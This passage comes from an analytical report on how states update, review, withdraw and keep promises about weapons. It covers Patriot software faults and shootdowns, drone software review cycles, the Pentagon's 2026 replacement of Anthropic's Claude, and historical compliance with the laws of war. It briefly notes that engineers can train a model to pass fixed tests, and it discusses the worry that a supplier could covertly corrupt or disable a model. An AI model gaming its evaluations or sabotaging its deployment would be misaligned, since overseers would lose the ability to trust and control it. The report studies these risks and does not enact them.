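2. The office finds the money. A small repair can come out of an existing maintenance contract, but a new function often needs its own budget, which the Pentagon starts preparing about two years before it can spend the money.
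3. Engineers, often the original contractor's, write the change. If the fault is in AI that recognises targets, they may have to collect and label new images and retrain the model.
4. Testers try the new version in simulators, on the weapon's own hardware and then on a range. They also repeat old tests, because a repair can break something that used to work.
5. Safety and cybersecurity officials certify the new version, and lawyers may have to review it.
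6. Technicians install it on every weapon in the fleet, including those at sea or in combat. Some may have computers too old to run it.

An emergency can shorten the first five steps to days, but the sixth may still take too long. GAO investigated one such case after the 1991 Gulf War. Patriot's computer measured time in tenths of a second, a fraction it could not store exactly, and the tiny error this caused grew for as long as the computer ran. After 100 hours, the error was about a third of a second. An Iraqi Scud missile would travel more than 500 metres in that time, so Patriot would search for it in the wrong part of the sky.

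On 11 February, Israel gave the US Army data showing that Patriot lost accuracy after eight hours of continuous use. The Army released corrected software five days later. On 21 February it warned crews about "very long" run times but did not say how long that was. By 25 February, a battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia had been running for more than 100 hours. It failed to intercept a Scud that day, and the missile hit a barracks and killed 28 American soldiers. The corrected software reached Dhahran the next day. Army officials told the auditors that arranging wartime transport had caused the delay.

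The crew could have cleared the error at any time by restarting the computer, but nobody had told them how often to do it. A warning that said how often would have reached them sooner than the new software and might have saved the soldiers.

Large upgrades are much slower. The Pentagon stopped accepting new F-35s in July 2023 because software for their new processors was not ready. A year later it began taking them with an interim version that was good enough only for training. In September 2025 GAO reported that the aircraft's main modernisation programme was at least five years late and more than $6 billion over its original estimate. Smaller changes are often slow too. GAO found in 2021 that only six of 36 weapon programmes using a software development method meant to be fast delivered new versions to users in under three months.

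AI is now shortening the third step, because it can write much of the code. The Pentagon's September 2026 guidance on mission software, as Harper describes it, leaves the later steps in place. A person must approve any AI-generated change to a safety-critical function, and the code must pass the same reviews and security tests as code written by hand. Programmes must also record the AI models, versions and significant datasets they used. If engineers produce changes ten times faster and the number of testers stays the same, the queue for testing will grow.

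These delays apply to correcting a weapon, but a commander can stop its use the same day by giving an order. Until the correction arrives, the commander has to choose between using a weapon with a known fault and going without it, and that choice depends on what else is available.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The US Army faced this choice in Iraq in 2003, where it used Patriot mainly against ballistic missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005), a Pentagon advisory panel, found that Patriot engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas it protected, and that none did any damage. But Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado on 23 March and an American F/A-18 on 2 April, killing three aircrew. In a third incident, a US aircraft fired on a Patriot battery after mistaking it for an enemy one.

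Patriot's computer tracks nearby objects in the air and classifies them by features such as speed and flight path. In semi-automatic mode, an operator must approve each launch. In automatic mode, the computer launches unless an operator stops it.

The computer classified the Tornado, which was descending on its way back to base, as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. According to a British board of inquiry, the computer's operators had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They received no reply to the electronic signal that friendly aircraft should answer, and fired in what they thought was self-defence. The computer's rules for recognising these missiles were very broad because they covered models from all over the world. The inquiry judged that the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the operators had waited.

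A person therefore approved the shot that destroyed the Tornado. The F/A-18 case was different, according to *Army of None* (2018) by Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official. The battery's launchers were on standby and could not fire. When a false ballistic missile track appeared, headquarters ordered the battery to ready the launchers. But the system was in automatic mode and fired as soon as they were ready.

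These operators could hold fire, change modes or put the launchers on standby, but they had little independent information for judging the computer's classification. The Defense Science Board noted that a battery could be "very much alone", with a weak connection even to its own headquarters. The Army had also trained the operators to trust the software, a habit that later experiments on human override have studied.

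The panel thought this largely automatic way of operating suited a heavy missile attack but poorly suited Iraq, where coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties. Batteries may have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. Even an extremely reliable computer, one that made a dangerous mistake once in every million observations, would make two such mistakes in two million. By the panel's account, Patriot engaged nine enemy missiles and two friendly aircraft, so nearly a fifth of its targets were friendly.

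The panel recommended giving operators more oversight and control of major actions, which would require new software, displays and training. It wanted better links between air-defence systems and safe corridors for returning aircraft. It also wanted the military to repair Mode IV, the electronic system for telling friend from foe, which had performed very poorly. Mode IV had already done badly in many exercises, and the panel was puzzled that the problem "never garners enough resolve and support to result in a robust fix".

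The larger repairs went slowly. The panel heard a briefing on Mode IV's successor in February 2004, but US forces did not retire Mode IV until around 2020. The Army's new network for sharing radar data between air-defence units entered full production in 2023, 20 years after the shootdowns. Patriot was due to turn gradually into a new system called MEADS by about 2015, but in 2011 the United States decided not to buy MEADS, and the Army still uses Patriot.

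Withdrawing Patriot was never a realistic option, because the Army had nothing comparable against ballistic missiles. The lack of a substitute also weakens any general promise to withdraw weapons that malfunction. An army can keep that promise if it has a replacement, but otherwise it will probably accept some deaths from friendly fire, as it did with Patriot.

### Drones that armies replace in weeks

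Cheap drones avoid most of these problems, because new software can go into the next batch. Wood and Hamilton (2026), in *Winning by the Rules*, point out that Ukraine can adapt its drones, software and tactics within days, while the United States and its NATO allies generally cannot. A force whose drones had a bad recognition model could get rid of the model within a month by using up its stock of drones.

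Speed creates a different problem when reviewing a version takes longer than producing the next one. Suppose engineers finish a new version of a drone's software every two weeks and a full review takes eight. If the army waits for each review, its drones will always fly with software that is at least eight weeks old, which may be useless against an enemy that has changed its jamming or camouflage. An army at war will therefore be tempted to use software that nobody has fully checked.

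Wood and Hamilton argue that the difficulty lies in the models themselves, so cutting red tape would not solve it. A small change to the training data can alter a large model's behaviour in ways that are hard to interpret. A late review also wastes work, because a fault it uncovers may already be in every version engineers have built since the fault first appeared. Wood and Hamilton propose placing military lawyers and operational advisers inside defence companies, where engineers could consult them throughout development.

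The proposal would probably catch some problems early and cost little. But companies would decide when to ask for advice, and those most in need of a lawyer may be the least likely to consult one. An adviser who has spent a year helping to design a drone may also find it hard to object to the result. The proposal would work best as preparation for an independent review, with someone else making the final decision.

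Armies could also review the limits within which a model may change instead of reviewing every version. For example, they could approve a drone for use against armoured vehicles in open country for six months, and let engineers retrain its software freely as long as each version passed a fixed set of tests. Officials would have to repeat the review only if a version failed, the drone's use changed or the six months ran out. The weakness is that engineers who know the tests can train a model to pass them.

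### When a modified weapon needs a new legal review

The law only roughly defines when a software change requires a new legal review. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I applies to a "new weapon, means or method of warfare" but does not define "new". The ICRC said in a 2006 guide that reviews should also cover existing weapons that have been modified in a way that alters their function. The United States has conducted legal reviews as a matter of policy since 1974, and Wood and Hamilton note that these reviews draw on the same evidence as senior reviews.

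The size of a change to a weapon is a poor guide to whether it raises legal questions. The land-based Phalanx used largely the same gun as the Navy's, but stray rounds that fall into the water at sea could have fallen on houses in Iraq. The Army therefore used ammunition that destroys itself in the air if it misses. A lawyer would want to know about the new surroundings even if engineers had not changed any code, whereas a complete rewrite of the software that controls the gun's cooling would probably raise no legal question.

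A sensible rule would require a new review when a change affects what the weapon attacks, where it operates, what damage it does or how often it hits the wrong target. The first three effects are easy to recognise, but the last is hard because engineers who retrain a recognition model don't know in advance whether it will make more mistakes.

Tests can show whether an update has made a system worse, but they take a lot of data. Suppose the old version of a drone's software mistakes 1 per cent of farm lorries for military ones, and the new version mistakes 1.4 per cent. That is a 40 per cent increase in a potentially lethal error. In a test with 1,000 pictures of lorries, the old version would make about ten mistakes and the new one about 14, a difference that could easily be due to chance. To have a four-in-five chance of detecting the increase by the usual statistical standard, testers would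 need nearly 12,000 pictures for each version. They could use fewer if both versions classified the same pictures. The pictures would also have to resemble the place where the drone will fly next.

A state could honestly but wrongly believe that a monthly update had changed nothing of legal importance. Small changes add up, so testers should compare each new version with the one the lawyers originally approved, as well as with last month's.

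### Weapons sold abroad

Once a government has sold a weapon, it cannot order the buyer to stop using it. The United States delivered 79 F-14 fighters to Iran before the 1979 revolution. It then cut off spare parts, but Iran kept some of the aircraft flying for more than 40 years. A sales contract may restrict how the buyer uses a weapon and forbid its resale. If the buyer breaks those terms, the seller can refuse future sales but cannot get the weapon back.

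A seller's main leverage is over maintenance and new software. Israel sold Harpy loitering munitions to China in the 1990s. In 2004 China sent some back for an upgrade, and the United States pressed Israel to keep them. Israel returned them the next year without the upgrade, which prevented an improvement but left China with the weapons.

The same leverage worries buyers. In March 2025, amid European fears that Washington could disable allies' F-35s, the Pentagon office that runs the programme said the aircraft had no "kill switch". Few buyers found this fully reassuring, since they still depend on the United States for parts and updates, and even an aircraft that nobody can switch off remotely will become less useful if the updates stop.

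Cheap munitions give the seller much less leverage, because the buyer may use them up before they need any maintenance. If the seller later discovers that the recognition software confuses ambulances with troop carriers, it can send a correction but cannot make the buyer install it. A seller could make the software stop selecting targets after an expiry date, but buyers would dislike that, and a rival supplier would offer them a drone with no expiry date. The final Political Declaration has no clause on exports, so even the endorsing states have made no specific promise to each other about the weapons they sell.

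### Replacing Claude at the Pentagon

In 2026 the Pentagon was worried about one of its own suppliers, Anthropic, and their dispute became a test of how quickly a military can replace an AI model it already uses. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. The Pentagon had a special version, Claude Gov, from March 2025. It also used Claude in the Maven targeting system. Anthropic's terms already allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

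When the Pentagon asked Anthropic in autumn 2025 to accept "all lawful uses", the company gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On 24 February 2026, Hegseth gave the company three days to drop them. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage military systems, or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, refused on 26 February.

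The next day, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for departments such as the Pentagon. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company. Anthropic was to keep providing services for up to six months during the transition. In early March, the Pentagon's chief information officer told the department to remove the company's products within 180 days.

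#### The Pentagon's case

Hegseth told Anthropic that no vendor would hold a veto over the department. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, wrote that the company could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war. He also said that Anthropic's leaders had suggested in December that officials could call them in real time to request an exception to a restriction. Commanders would not want to make such a call during combat.

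Michael was also alarmed that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) uses press reports in the court record to identify the operation as the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that the company had no objection to Claude's use in the operation.

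The fear of a remote shutdown turned out to have little basis. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found it undisputed that Anthropic could not access, alter or shut down a model once it was running on the Pentagon's systems. The company also could not see what officials asked the model. In court, the government instead argued that Anthropic might secretly corrupt future versions. That is a more serious concern, because the Pentagon needs new versions to keep up. But the Pentagon tests each version before use, and any supplier of a large AI model poses the same risk.

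#### Anthropic's case

Anthropic argued that it knew its models' failings better than its customers did. Amodei told the Pentagon that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the harm a mistake might cause. This technical judgment could change as models improved. The objection to mass surveillance was partly technical, since Claude might collect more information about Americans than the user intended. But it was mainly about the law, which legislators had written before AI made it possible to analyse so much data about so many people.

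The second objection is easier to criticise. In a democracy, people generally expect legislators and courts to fix gaps in surveillance law, not an unelected company like Anthropic. The company could reply that it was only declining to sell a product for two purposes, and that the Pentagon was free to buy another. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch suppliers.

The restrictions would also have been hard to enforce, because they existed only in the contract and Anthropic could not directly see how the Pentagon used Claude. The Pentagon's refusal, like that of the governments that declined to endorse the Pathways, suggests that it expected even unenforced limits to have some effect, though it may also have objected to the principle. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) noted in April that the Pentagon was not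 publicly known to be using Claude or any similar model inside an autonomous weapon.

#### The courts

Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. On 27 August the district court in California ruled for the company on most of its claims, finding that the government had unlawfully punished it for its public criticism and denied it a fair process. The first law concerned the risk that an "adversary" might sabotage a system, and the court saw no evidence that Anthropic would do so. The court also noted that Michael had emailed the company the day after the formal designation, saying the two sides were "very close" to a deal. The ruling left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

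On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation under the second, broader law. That law covers the risk that "any person" might manipulate a product, and the majority held that good intentions made no difference. The majority reasoned that Anthropic shapes each new version through training, and that the Pentagon cannot use systems that stay "trapped in amber". The dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, thought Congress had meant deliberate subversion. Bot Mutiny reports that she warned the next supplier would also have to accept the defence secretary's demands or risk being designated a threat.

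On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Clearinghouse court-case database entry *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it. For now, one designation has been struck down and the other remains in force.

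#### How the replacement went

The Pentagon has finished replacing Anthropic's tools, although the lawsuits continue. Michael said on 10 September that about 90 per cent of the classified work had moved to other models and that Maven had switched "months ago" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). By early October the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools, according to a BBC report in Prensa Libre (*El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic*, 2026). The move took about seven months, slightly longer than the six Hegseth had allowed.

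That is very fast by the standards of Patriot or the F-35. The Pentagon had three advantages: Claude ran on computers rather than inside thousands of separate weapons, rival companies sold similar models, and the president and defence secretary both wanted the change. Even so, Michael called the Pentagon's reliance on a single model a mistake. The Pentagon could have moved faster still if it had already been using two models.

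The change's effect on the quality of the work is harder to judge. *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that Sankar, the technology chief of Palantir, which supplies Maven, said the change had no operational impact. Michael said that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT better and found xAI's Grok much faster. Both men had reasons to present the move as a success, and neither speed nor popularity shows how often a model puts the wrong building on a target list.

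The court in California found that to correct a model like Claude, Anthropic has to train a new model and replace the old one completely. Engineers cannot correct such a model the way they correct ordinary software. Correcting this kind of AI is therefore almost the same as replacing it, and every correction requires a new round of tests.

The Pentagon has shown that it can revise its networked AI. But it did so to remove a supplier that insisted on limits, and NSPM-11 now directs agencies to prevent other suppliers from gaining similar control. A foreign government should not count on a restriction in a company's contract if the state can replace the company within seven months.

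### Technical limits, money and will

Some obstacles to changing a weapon would remain even if a government had unlimited money and wanted to change it. The government still could not recall a munition that has no receiver, take back weapons it had already sold, or be sure from a small test that a retrained model was as safe as the old one. These limits are severe, but designers and sellers can foresee most of them. An army that wants to be able to change a weapon later has to pay for the receiver, spare computing power and test data before it needs them.

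Money explains much of the rest. Installing new computers across a fleet, developing a successor and keeping a second supplier ready are all expensive. Testing costs less, but it is easy to cut because the damage may not appear for years. A state that promises lifelong testing while reducing its number of testers gives others good reason to doubt the promise.

Resolve probably matters most in the cases that look like technical problems. The military knew before 2003 that Mode IV worked badly but did not retire it until around 2020. Telling friend from foe in a crowded sky is difficult, but the advisers who studied the shootdowns blamed a lack of resolve. Moving Maven to a different model was also complicated, and the Pentagon finished it within months because its leaders insisted. They wanted to remove a restriction on what the military could do, and the history of these weapons shows no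 government adding a restriction as quickly.

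## The wartime record of pledges about weapons

In the worked model, promises about weapons are hardest to keep during a war. States made many such promises in the twentieth century and then fought one another, so there is a record of which ones they kept.

### A century of compliance data

*The Laws of War as an International Institution* (Morrow 2009) covers wars between states from the Boxer Rebellion of 1900 to the Gulf War of 1991. Each case is one state's conduct towards one enemy on one issue, so Germany's treatment of French prisoners in the First World War and France's treatment of German prisoners are separate cases. The nine issues include prisoners, civilians, aerial bombing, war at sea, and chemical and biological weapons. Researchers used histories and news reports to score how serious and how frequent each side's violations were, following the coding rules in *Compliance with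 the Laws of War* (Morrow and Jo 2006).

Of the 947 cases with usable evidence, 41 per cent showed no violations, 32 per cent showed only minor violations or infrequent major ones, and 21 per cent showed frequent major violations. In the remaining 6 per cent, the state more or less ignored the rule.

Enemies tended to behave alike. The two sides differed by at most one level on this four-level scale in over 90 per cent of comparisons. Once one side had broken a rule, the other had about a five-in-six chance of breaking it within five days, although some of these apparent responses may have been attacks it had already planned.

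The subject of a rule affected compliance at least as much as the enemy's conduct did. States complied best with the rules on chemical and biological weapons and worst with those protecting civilians. Morrow's explanation is that any soldier with a rifle can shoot a civilian, but nobody can fire a gas shell until commanders issue one. When individual soldiers can break a rule, the enemy can't tell whether a violation was indiscipline or policy, and may retaliate for something commanders never ordered.

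Ratifying a treaty seems to make little difference to compliance until Morrow controls for the issue, the type of government and the enemy's behaviour. With those controls, democracies that have ratified a treaty comply better than democracies that haven't, while ratification barely changes what other governments do, as Morrow had already reported in *When Do States Follow the Laws of War?* (2007). When both sides have ratified, each also reacts 28 to 162 per cent more strongly to the other's violations, depending on the comparison.

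That stronger reaction seems to deter the first breach. On the issues that commanders control most tightly, both sides complied fully in 57 per cent of cases where both had ratified and in 37 per cent where neither had. Once someone broke one of these rules, joint ratification did not limit the damage.

First violations usually come early. A side has about a 15 per cent chance of breaking a given rule in the first month of a war, and the daily risk then falls steeply. Morrow argues that a state expecting to gain from a breach has no reason to wait. The risk may also fall because the least reliable states break the rules at once, so the later figures reflect the more reliable ones. The data give little support to the common idea that states keep their promises until they are losing and desperate.

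Morrow also looked for retaliation across issues, such as mistreating prisoners in response to the bombing of a city, and found no regular pattern of it. This is good for the laws of war as a whole, because breaking one rule need not lead to violations of the others. But a state that breaks a promise about drones can probably expect the enemy to retaliate only with drones, which gives it less reason to keep the promise.

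### Three restraints in one war

Averages can't show why a particular promise broke. *Military Culture and Inadvertent Escalation in World War II* (Legro, 1994) compares three kinds of warfare that Britain and Germany both wanted to restrain in 1939: submarine attacks on merchant ships, the bombing of civilians, and poison gas. Restraint failed for submarine attacks and bombing but held for gas. Accidents happened in all three, so Legro asked why some led to escalation and others did not.

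Legro's explanation is military culture, an armed service's beliefs about the right way to fight. The British air force had built itself around bombing an enemy's homeland, while the German air force mainly supported the army. In May 1940 British bombers struck Mönchengladbach, possibly by accident, and Germany did not retaliate. On 24 August twelve German bombers missed their targets and hit London, killing four people. Churchill had been asking about bombing Berlin since July, and he sent about 100 bombers against it the next day, although there were good reasons to suspect that the Germans had hit London by mistake.

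Legro tested four theories against seven outcomes. The cultural theory fitted all seven, and the traditional view that every military favours escalation fitted three. The other two theories, that escalation comes from the confusion of battle or from fear of a surprise attack, fitted no more than three. But Legro already knew the outcomes when he worked out what each theory predicted, and a historian with that knowledge can usually find a cultural belief that fits them.

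### What the two studies cannot separate

States choose which treaties to join. A democracy that expects to bomb cities is unlikely to ratify a ban on bombing them, so compliance after ratification may reflect the choice of treaty more than the treaty's effect. Downs and colleagues illustrated the same problem with orchestras that chose easier pieces.

German prison camps show how hard it is to isolate the effect of the law. *Gaming the Laws of War*, Chilton's review of Morrow's finished book, reports that about 4 per cent of Western prisoners died in the camps, against 57 per cent of Soviet prisoners. Morrow points out that the Soviet Union had not ratified the relevant treaty. But Nazi leaders saw the war in the east as a racial war and would probably have let Soviet prisoners starve whatever Moscow had signed.

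Morrow's dataset also makes the ban on gas look more effective than it was. The coders assumed that any country could have made chemical weapons, and they recorded full compliance if specialist histories reported no use. Two armies that never had chemical weapons therefore count as two cases of full compliance. For other issues, the bias may run the other way or be impossible to judge, because soldiers hide atrocities.

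Legro chose three restraints from one war between two countries, and both governments wanted all three at the outset. The article therefore cannot show what happens when one side never wanted the restraint. It also concentrates on accidents, and Legro examines deliberate decisions in a longer study, *Cooperation under Fire*.

Neither body of research covers modern political declarations, but Chilton's inference that pressing reluctant states to ratify makes ratification less informative also applies to them. Diplomats can collect more endorsements for a declaration on military AI by persuading governments that don't intend to honor it, but a signature then becomes weaker evidence of commitment.

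### The submarine rule of 1936

The London Protocol of 1936 was far more specific than any current pledge about military AI. A submarine could not sink a merchant ship without first putting its passengers, crew and papers in a safe place, unless the ship persistently refused to stop or resisted a search. Lifeboats counted as safe only if the weather was good enough and land or another ship was close. All the major naval powers had accepted the rule. The protocol had no expiry date and no procedure for leaving.

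The rule also required submarines to give up their main protection, concealment. To search a ship, a submarine had to surface, where a hidden gun or an aircraft could destroy it.

German U-boats began the war under orders to obey the rules on searching merchant ships before sinking them, because Hitler hoped to avoid conflict with Britain and the United States. Karl Dönitz, who commanded the U-boats, repeated the order to the captains on 3 September 1939. That evening the submarine U-30 torpedoed the British liner *Athenia*, killing 112 people. Its captain, Fritz-Julius Lemp, said he had mistaken the liner for an armed warship because it was zigzagging without lights. But Legro writes that the liner had its lights on and was not zigzagging, the evening was clear, and U-30 was close enough to see that the ship had no guns. The U-boat service had trained its captains to sink merchant ships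 and not to miss a chance, and had explained the search procedure to them only on the eve of war.

British crews had learned different habits. In December the submarine *Salmon* sighted the German liner *Bremen*, surfaced and ordered it to stop, as the protocol required. A German aircraft then drove the submarine off. The *Bremen* was carrying troops, so the *Salmon* could lawfully have sunk it without warning.

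Britain treated the sinking of the *Athenia* as a deliberate attack and took defensive measures, which German officers then cited as grounds for dropping the restrictions. By October Germany was largely attacking British merchant ships without warning, and Britain began doing the same to German ships the following spring. A German staff paper from September 1939 proposed breaking the rule without admitting it, by having captains sink darkened ships and write in their logs that they had mistaken them for warships. Dönitz later testified that the navy never issued such an order, but one biographer concluded that the practice was official policy. A drone unit today could similarly switch off an abort link and record that the enemy had jammed it.

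The American decision was faster and more open. The United States had entered the First World War partly because German submarines sank merchant ships without warning. On 7 December 1941, within about five hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor, Admiral Harold Stark, the chief of naval operations, ordered the fleet to "execute against Japan unrestricted air and submarine warfare". The historian Joel Holwitt has shown that naval officers had been preparing for this decision for months. American submarines sank more than 1,000 Japanese merchant ships during the war.

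The American case is hard to reconcile with a purely cultural explanation. By Legro's own account, the US Navy, like the British, had neglected submarines before the war and had not trained them to attack trade. It still abandoned the rule on the first day, because Japan was an island empire that depended on shipping, and submarines were among the few weapons that could reach it at once.

Violators also faced little punishment for breaking the promise. The Nuremberg tribunal found in 1946 that Dönitz had violated the protocol but declined to base any of his sentence on that finding. It cited Britain's order to sink all ships in the Skagerrak and Admiral Chester Nimitz's statement that the United States had fought without restrictions from its first day in the war. The rule was specific and sinkings were hard to hide, but it failed because the temptation to break it was strong and every government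 able to punish violations had also committed them.

### Why armies held back gas

Britain and Germany kept their promise not to use gas on the battlefields of Europe through nearly six years of war. Both had joined the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which in effect banned first use. They repeated the pledge to each other in 1939, and both then prepared for gas warfare.

Several incidents in the Second World War could have started gas warfare. Polish troops defending a bridge at Jaslo in 1939 used mustard gas and killed several Germans. The German army assumed that the Polish high command had not ordered it, and General Franz Halder stopped the foreign ministry from using the incident as propaganda. In 1941 German units sent in five reports of Soviet gas attacks. Twelve soldiers had mustard burns, but the army judged the evidence insufficient.

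The worst accident was at Bari in Italy in December 1943. During a German air raid, a bomb hit an American supply ship carrying 2,000 mustard bombs, and gas spread through the harbour and over the town. Around 1,000 civilians died, as well as soldiers, many of them from contaminated water and air. The Allies censored the medical reports. When they could no longer keep the secret, they prepared a statement saying their policy was still not to use gas first.

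Fear of retaliation is the most familiar explanation for restraint in using gas. Each side could have gassed the other's cities, and German leaders wrongly suspected that the Allies also had nerve agents. The explanation fits the cases where restraint failed, since Italy in Ethiopia and Japan in China used gas against opponents who could not retaliate with it. It also fits wartime British documents, which show that in 1942 the army preferred to ignore Japanese gas attacks in China because India was vulnerable.

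Legro argues that fear cannot fully explain this restraint. Gas works best in a surprise attack, so two frightened armies should each have been tempted to strike first and quick to believe the worst of the other. Instead, both held back and were slow to suspect the other. Legro attributes this to both armies' dislike of the weapon. German officers wanted fast armoured advances, which contaminated ground and slow supply columns would have delayed. British officers remembered gas as a nuisance that civilian chemists had imposed on them, and the air force did not want it to displace high explosive. In 1944, when India was no longer in danger, the British chiefs of staff still refused to accept the evidence of Japanese gas attacks. That summer Churchill pressed them to consider using gas against Germany, and they advised against it.

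Moral revulsion probably did less to prevent gas warfare. Germany murdered people in gas chambers on an enormous scale while its army held back gas at the front. The legal promise may have helped by giving both sides an obvious limit to keep to. But the United States observed the Geneva Protocol without having ratified it, so ratification was not essential.

Fear and distaste are hard to separate, because generals who dislike a weapon are also more ready to believe warnings about retaliation, but both discouraged use. In the submarine war, by contrast, a service that had trained for years to sink merchant ships faced a rule against doing so.

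### Leaving the landmine ban

The 1997 Mine Ban Treaty, or Ottawa Convention, sets a procedure for states to withdraw from a binding promise. Members may not use, make or stockpile anti-personnel mines "under any circumstances". To leave, a state must explain its reasons to the other members, the United Nations and the Security Council, then wait six months. If it is in an armed conflict when the six months end, its withdrawal does not take effect until the conflict is over.

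On 18 March 2025, the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland recommended leaving the Ottawa Convention, which bans anti-personnel mines. They cited the threat from Russia, which never joined the treaty. Finland announced the same intention two weeks later. All five parliaments voted to leave by large majorities.

| State | Formal notice | Date of exit |
|---|---|---|
| Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
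| Finland | 10 July 2025 | 10 January 2026 |
| Poland | 20 August 2025 | 20 February 2026 |

These states took between nine and eleven months to go from announcing their withdrawal to leaving the treaty. Half of the wars in Morrow's data lasted less than eight months. Getting mines takes even longer. Finland and Poland had each destroyed more than a million to comply with the treaty, so they had to buy or manufacture new ones.

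The rule on leaving during a conflict is meant to hold members to the ban when they most want to escape it. But it also gives a state that fears war a reason to leave while still at peace, since it may not be able to leave later. All five left while at peace. Norway, which also borders Russia, stayed in, so a border with Russia did not by itself determine whether a state left.

Ukraine was already at war, so it could not withdraw. In July 2025 it notified the UN that it was suspending the treaty's operation. Its foreign ministry argued that nobody could have foreseen Russia's full-scale invasion when Ukraine ratified the treaty in 2005. General treaty law allows states to suspend an agreement after a fundamental change of circumstances, but only under narrow conditions. Several other members objected, and their legal case looks stronger. The treaty has no suspension clause, and war can hardly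 count as an unforeseen circumstance when the treaty bans a weapon of war and forbids withdrawal during a conflict. Ukraine's practical case is also easy to understand, because Russia was laying mines on a vast scale.

No court has ruled on the dispute, and Ukraine's allies went on arming it. The United States had already agreed in November 2024 to supply Ukraine with anti-personnel mines, while Ukraine was a member in good standing. So the treaty did not stop Ukraine from acquiring mines once its survival was at stake, but it did make Ukraine state its position in public, where other governments could contest it.

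A government could abandon the Political Declaration on military AI immediately, without a vote, notice or a reason. The five states that left the mine ban, by contrast, gave their neighbours and their own voters months to object. Mine-clearance charities and hostile militaries could also know the exit dates in advance.

### Autonomy against jamming in Ukraine

Jamming has given both armies in Ukraine a strong reason to reduce their drones' dependence on operators. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS estimated in 2025 that autonomous navigation raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20 per cent to around 70–80 per cent. If that is roughly right, an army needs less than a third as many drones to destroy the same number of vehicles. In the worked model, this makes g, the gain from breaking a promise, very large.

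In its most common form, this autonomy covers only the last stretch of flight, where jamming is often worst. A pilot selects a vehicle on the screen and locks on to it, and software steers the drone the rest of the way. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers 500 metres in 18 seconds. The pilot has chosen the target, but during those 18 seconds it may be impossible to call off the attack if a civilian walks into view. Lengthening the stretch to two kilometres raises the time to over a minute, and the drone could look the same from outside.

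Drones that find their own targets go much further, but the evidence for their use is thinner and often comes from people selling them. In October 2023 the Ukrainian maker of the Saker Scout told *New Scientist* that its drones had carried out a small number of attacks without a human operator. Neither army publishes figures showing how common such attacks have become.

Jamming has also led engineers to look for ways to keep the pilot in control. Since 2024 both armies have flown large numbers of drones that trail a thin optical fibre back to the pilot. Nobody can jam the fibre, so the pilot can watch and steer until impact. The cable adds weight, limits range and sometimes snags, but it gives an army most of the benefit of autonomy without the loss of control. This supports the suggestion from the theory of compliance that a better communications link can do more than a penalty to help a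 state keep its promise.

Ukraine has also changed its approval rules during the war, letting the defence ministry clear new drones after shortened tests instead of the lengthy state trials required in peacetime. Units can choose drones through an online marketplace and exchange points for some of them, which they earn from strikes confirmed on video. The system gets good designs to the front quickly, but it gives crews a reason to want a guidance module that hits more often and no comparable reason to want a working abort function. Little is public about whether the shortened tests examine what a drone does after it loses contact with its pilot.

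None of this breaks a pledge. Ukraine has endorsed the REAIM Pathways, but they contain nothing that would rule out AI guidance. Russia has endorsed neither the Pathways nor the Political Declaration. The war is better evidence of how quickly an army under jamming will give up part of an operator's control, and of its willingness to keep that control when offered a working link.

### American pressure for speed

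The United States is trying to copy Ukraine's pace, though it is not fighting for survival. On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to speed up the use of drones and robots across the armed forces. Vincent (2026) reports in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* that Hegseth sees the lesson of Ukraine as the need for a system that "maximizes the ability to adapt". The plan links operators directly with entrepreneurs and moves decisions and money closer to front-line units. Each service will set up a component command, according to Myers and Tucker (2026) in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*.

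The new command needs legislation, and its organisers were due to discuss its proposed powers with Congress by the end of December. Vincent reports that, according to their memo, the defence secretary can delegate existing powers if Congress does not act. A command built to field autonomous weapons quickly could then start work before legislators had decided what limits to place on it.

Guidance on weapons that shoot down or jam drones puts pressure on reviewers more directly. After a surge of unauthorised drone flights over American bases, Hegseth signed a memo on 28 September telling officials to treat delays in approving such weapons as operational risks. The memo is also meant to cut cybersecurity approval for tested systems from months to days or weeks (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*). A corrected version dated 5 November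 tells officials to record any delay or denial as a "risk of inaction" and report it to the counter-drone task force. Hegseth writes in this version that protection "will not be delayed by self-imposed restrictions" (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*).

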